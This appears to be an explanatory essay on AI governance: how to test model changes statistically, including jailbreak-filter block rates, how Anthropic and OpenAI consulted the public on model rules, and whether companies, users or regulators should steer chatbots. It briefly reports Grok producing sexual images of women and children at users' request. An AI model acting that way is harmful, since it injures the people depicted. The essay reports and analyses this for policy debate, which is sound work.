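Larger improvements are easier to confirm. If the company aimed for 1.5% instead of 2%, about 1,500 conversations per version would be enough. If a filter blocks all 300 attempts at one jailbreak, the assessor can be 95% confident that it blocks at least 99% of such attempts (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Anthropic did not say in its announcement about Fable how many attempts its figure of over 99% was based on.

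The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. If the assessor runs 380 scripts ten times each, the ten results for a script will tend to be alike, and the test will need more conversations than the formula gives. The company also has to keep the old version available so the assessor can test both versions with the same scripts and markers.

### Asking the public how models should behave

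A fault like Grok's is easy to recognise, but people disagree about much of what a chatbot should do, such as how it should discuss politics or sex. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public how their models should behave.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform. The team selected statements based on the votes, rewrote them by hand as principles and trained a model on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, but warns that the process is a kind of majority rule. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet tested how closely such a model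 follows each principle.

The public's model was an experiment, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic staff led the writing of the current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges contributions from outside reviewers. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that the document ranks Anthropic's instructions first, then those of the businesses that build on Claude, then users'.

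For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time and differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

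The 80% probably overstates support for the Model Spec itself. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the document. Participants also had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

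Both exercises were consultations, so the company could ignore any opinion the public gave. Anthropic's newer efforts are also consultations, although in *Inviting hard questions* (2026) the company promises to report publicly on what it does about the questions people send in. To give the public some power to decide, a company could go further than any exercise of this kind has and commit beforehand to adopt any proposal that wins, say, two-thirds support in every region, unless an independent panel finds it dangerous.

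### Who should steer

Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it, but only slightly more, 20%, trusted the federal government. Independent experts were the most trusted, at 43%.

The case for relying on companies is that they understand their systems and can change them quickly. xAI introduced its first restriction within days, while the regulators were still gathering evidence. But Grok's rivals already refused such requests, so xAI could probably have acted before the scandal.

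Users know what they want from a chatbot and notice when it fails them, so it is sensible to let them decide its tone, or how cautious it should be about risks adults take for themselves. But relying on users is a poor way to protect other people. The women and children in the Grok pictures were harmed mostly by what users wanted the system to do, so surveying satisfied users would not have helped them.

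Regulators can represent people who don't use the product, and they can compel a company to act. The main worry is that they will use that power to control speech. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that when a developer needs government approval to earn revenue, the government can extract concessions, including over what models may say. Musk likewise accused Britain of looking for an excuse to censor X. Ofcom responds that it judges whether a platform has taken suitable steps to protect people and does not tell it which posts to remove (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

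That distinction is useful but gives less protection with a chatbot, because the company's own system writes the answers and a required safeguard directly changes what it will say. The risk of censorship is fairly low when the rule concerns sexual images of children, and much higher when it concerns "misinformation" or "bias". Narrow legal definitions, published orders and quick access to a court would reduce that risk. Just Security argues that the US administration could not lawfully require approval before release without authority from Congress. Having to seek that authority would at least force a public debate about the standard.

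National orders can also conflict or affect more people than necessary. The June order concerned American security, but customers worldwide lost access to both models. The US administration has also pressed European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly. Companies can adapt filters and system instructions to each country's laws more easily than they can train a separate model for each country, so regulators should ask for these local changes where they are enough.

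Slow procedures protect companies from hasty or political decisions, but people can suffer harm while a case continues. Ofcom has to issue a provisional decision and consider X's reply before it can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. For the most serious continuing breaches, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it. The court can grant an interim order, which allows faster action without leaving the decision to the regulator alone.
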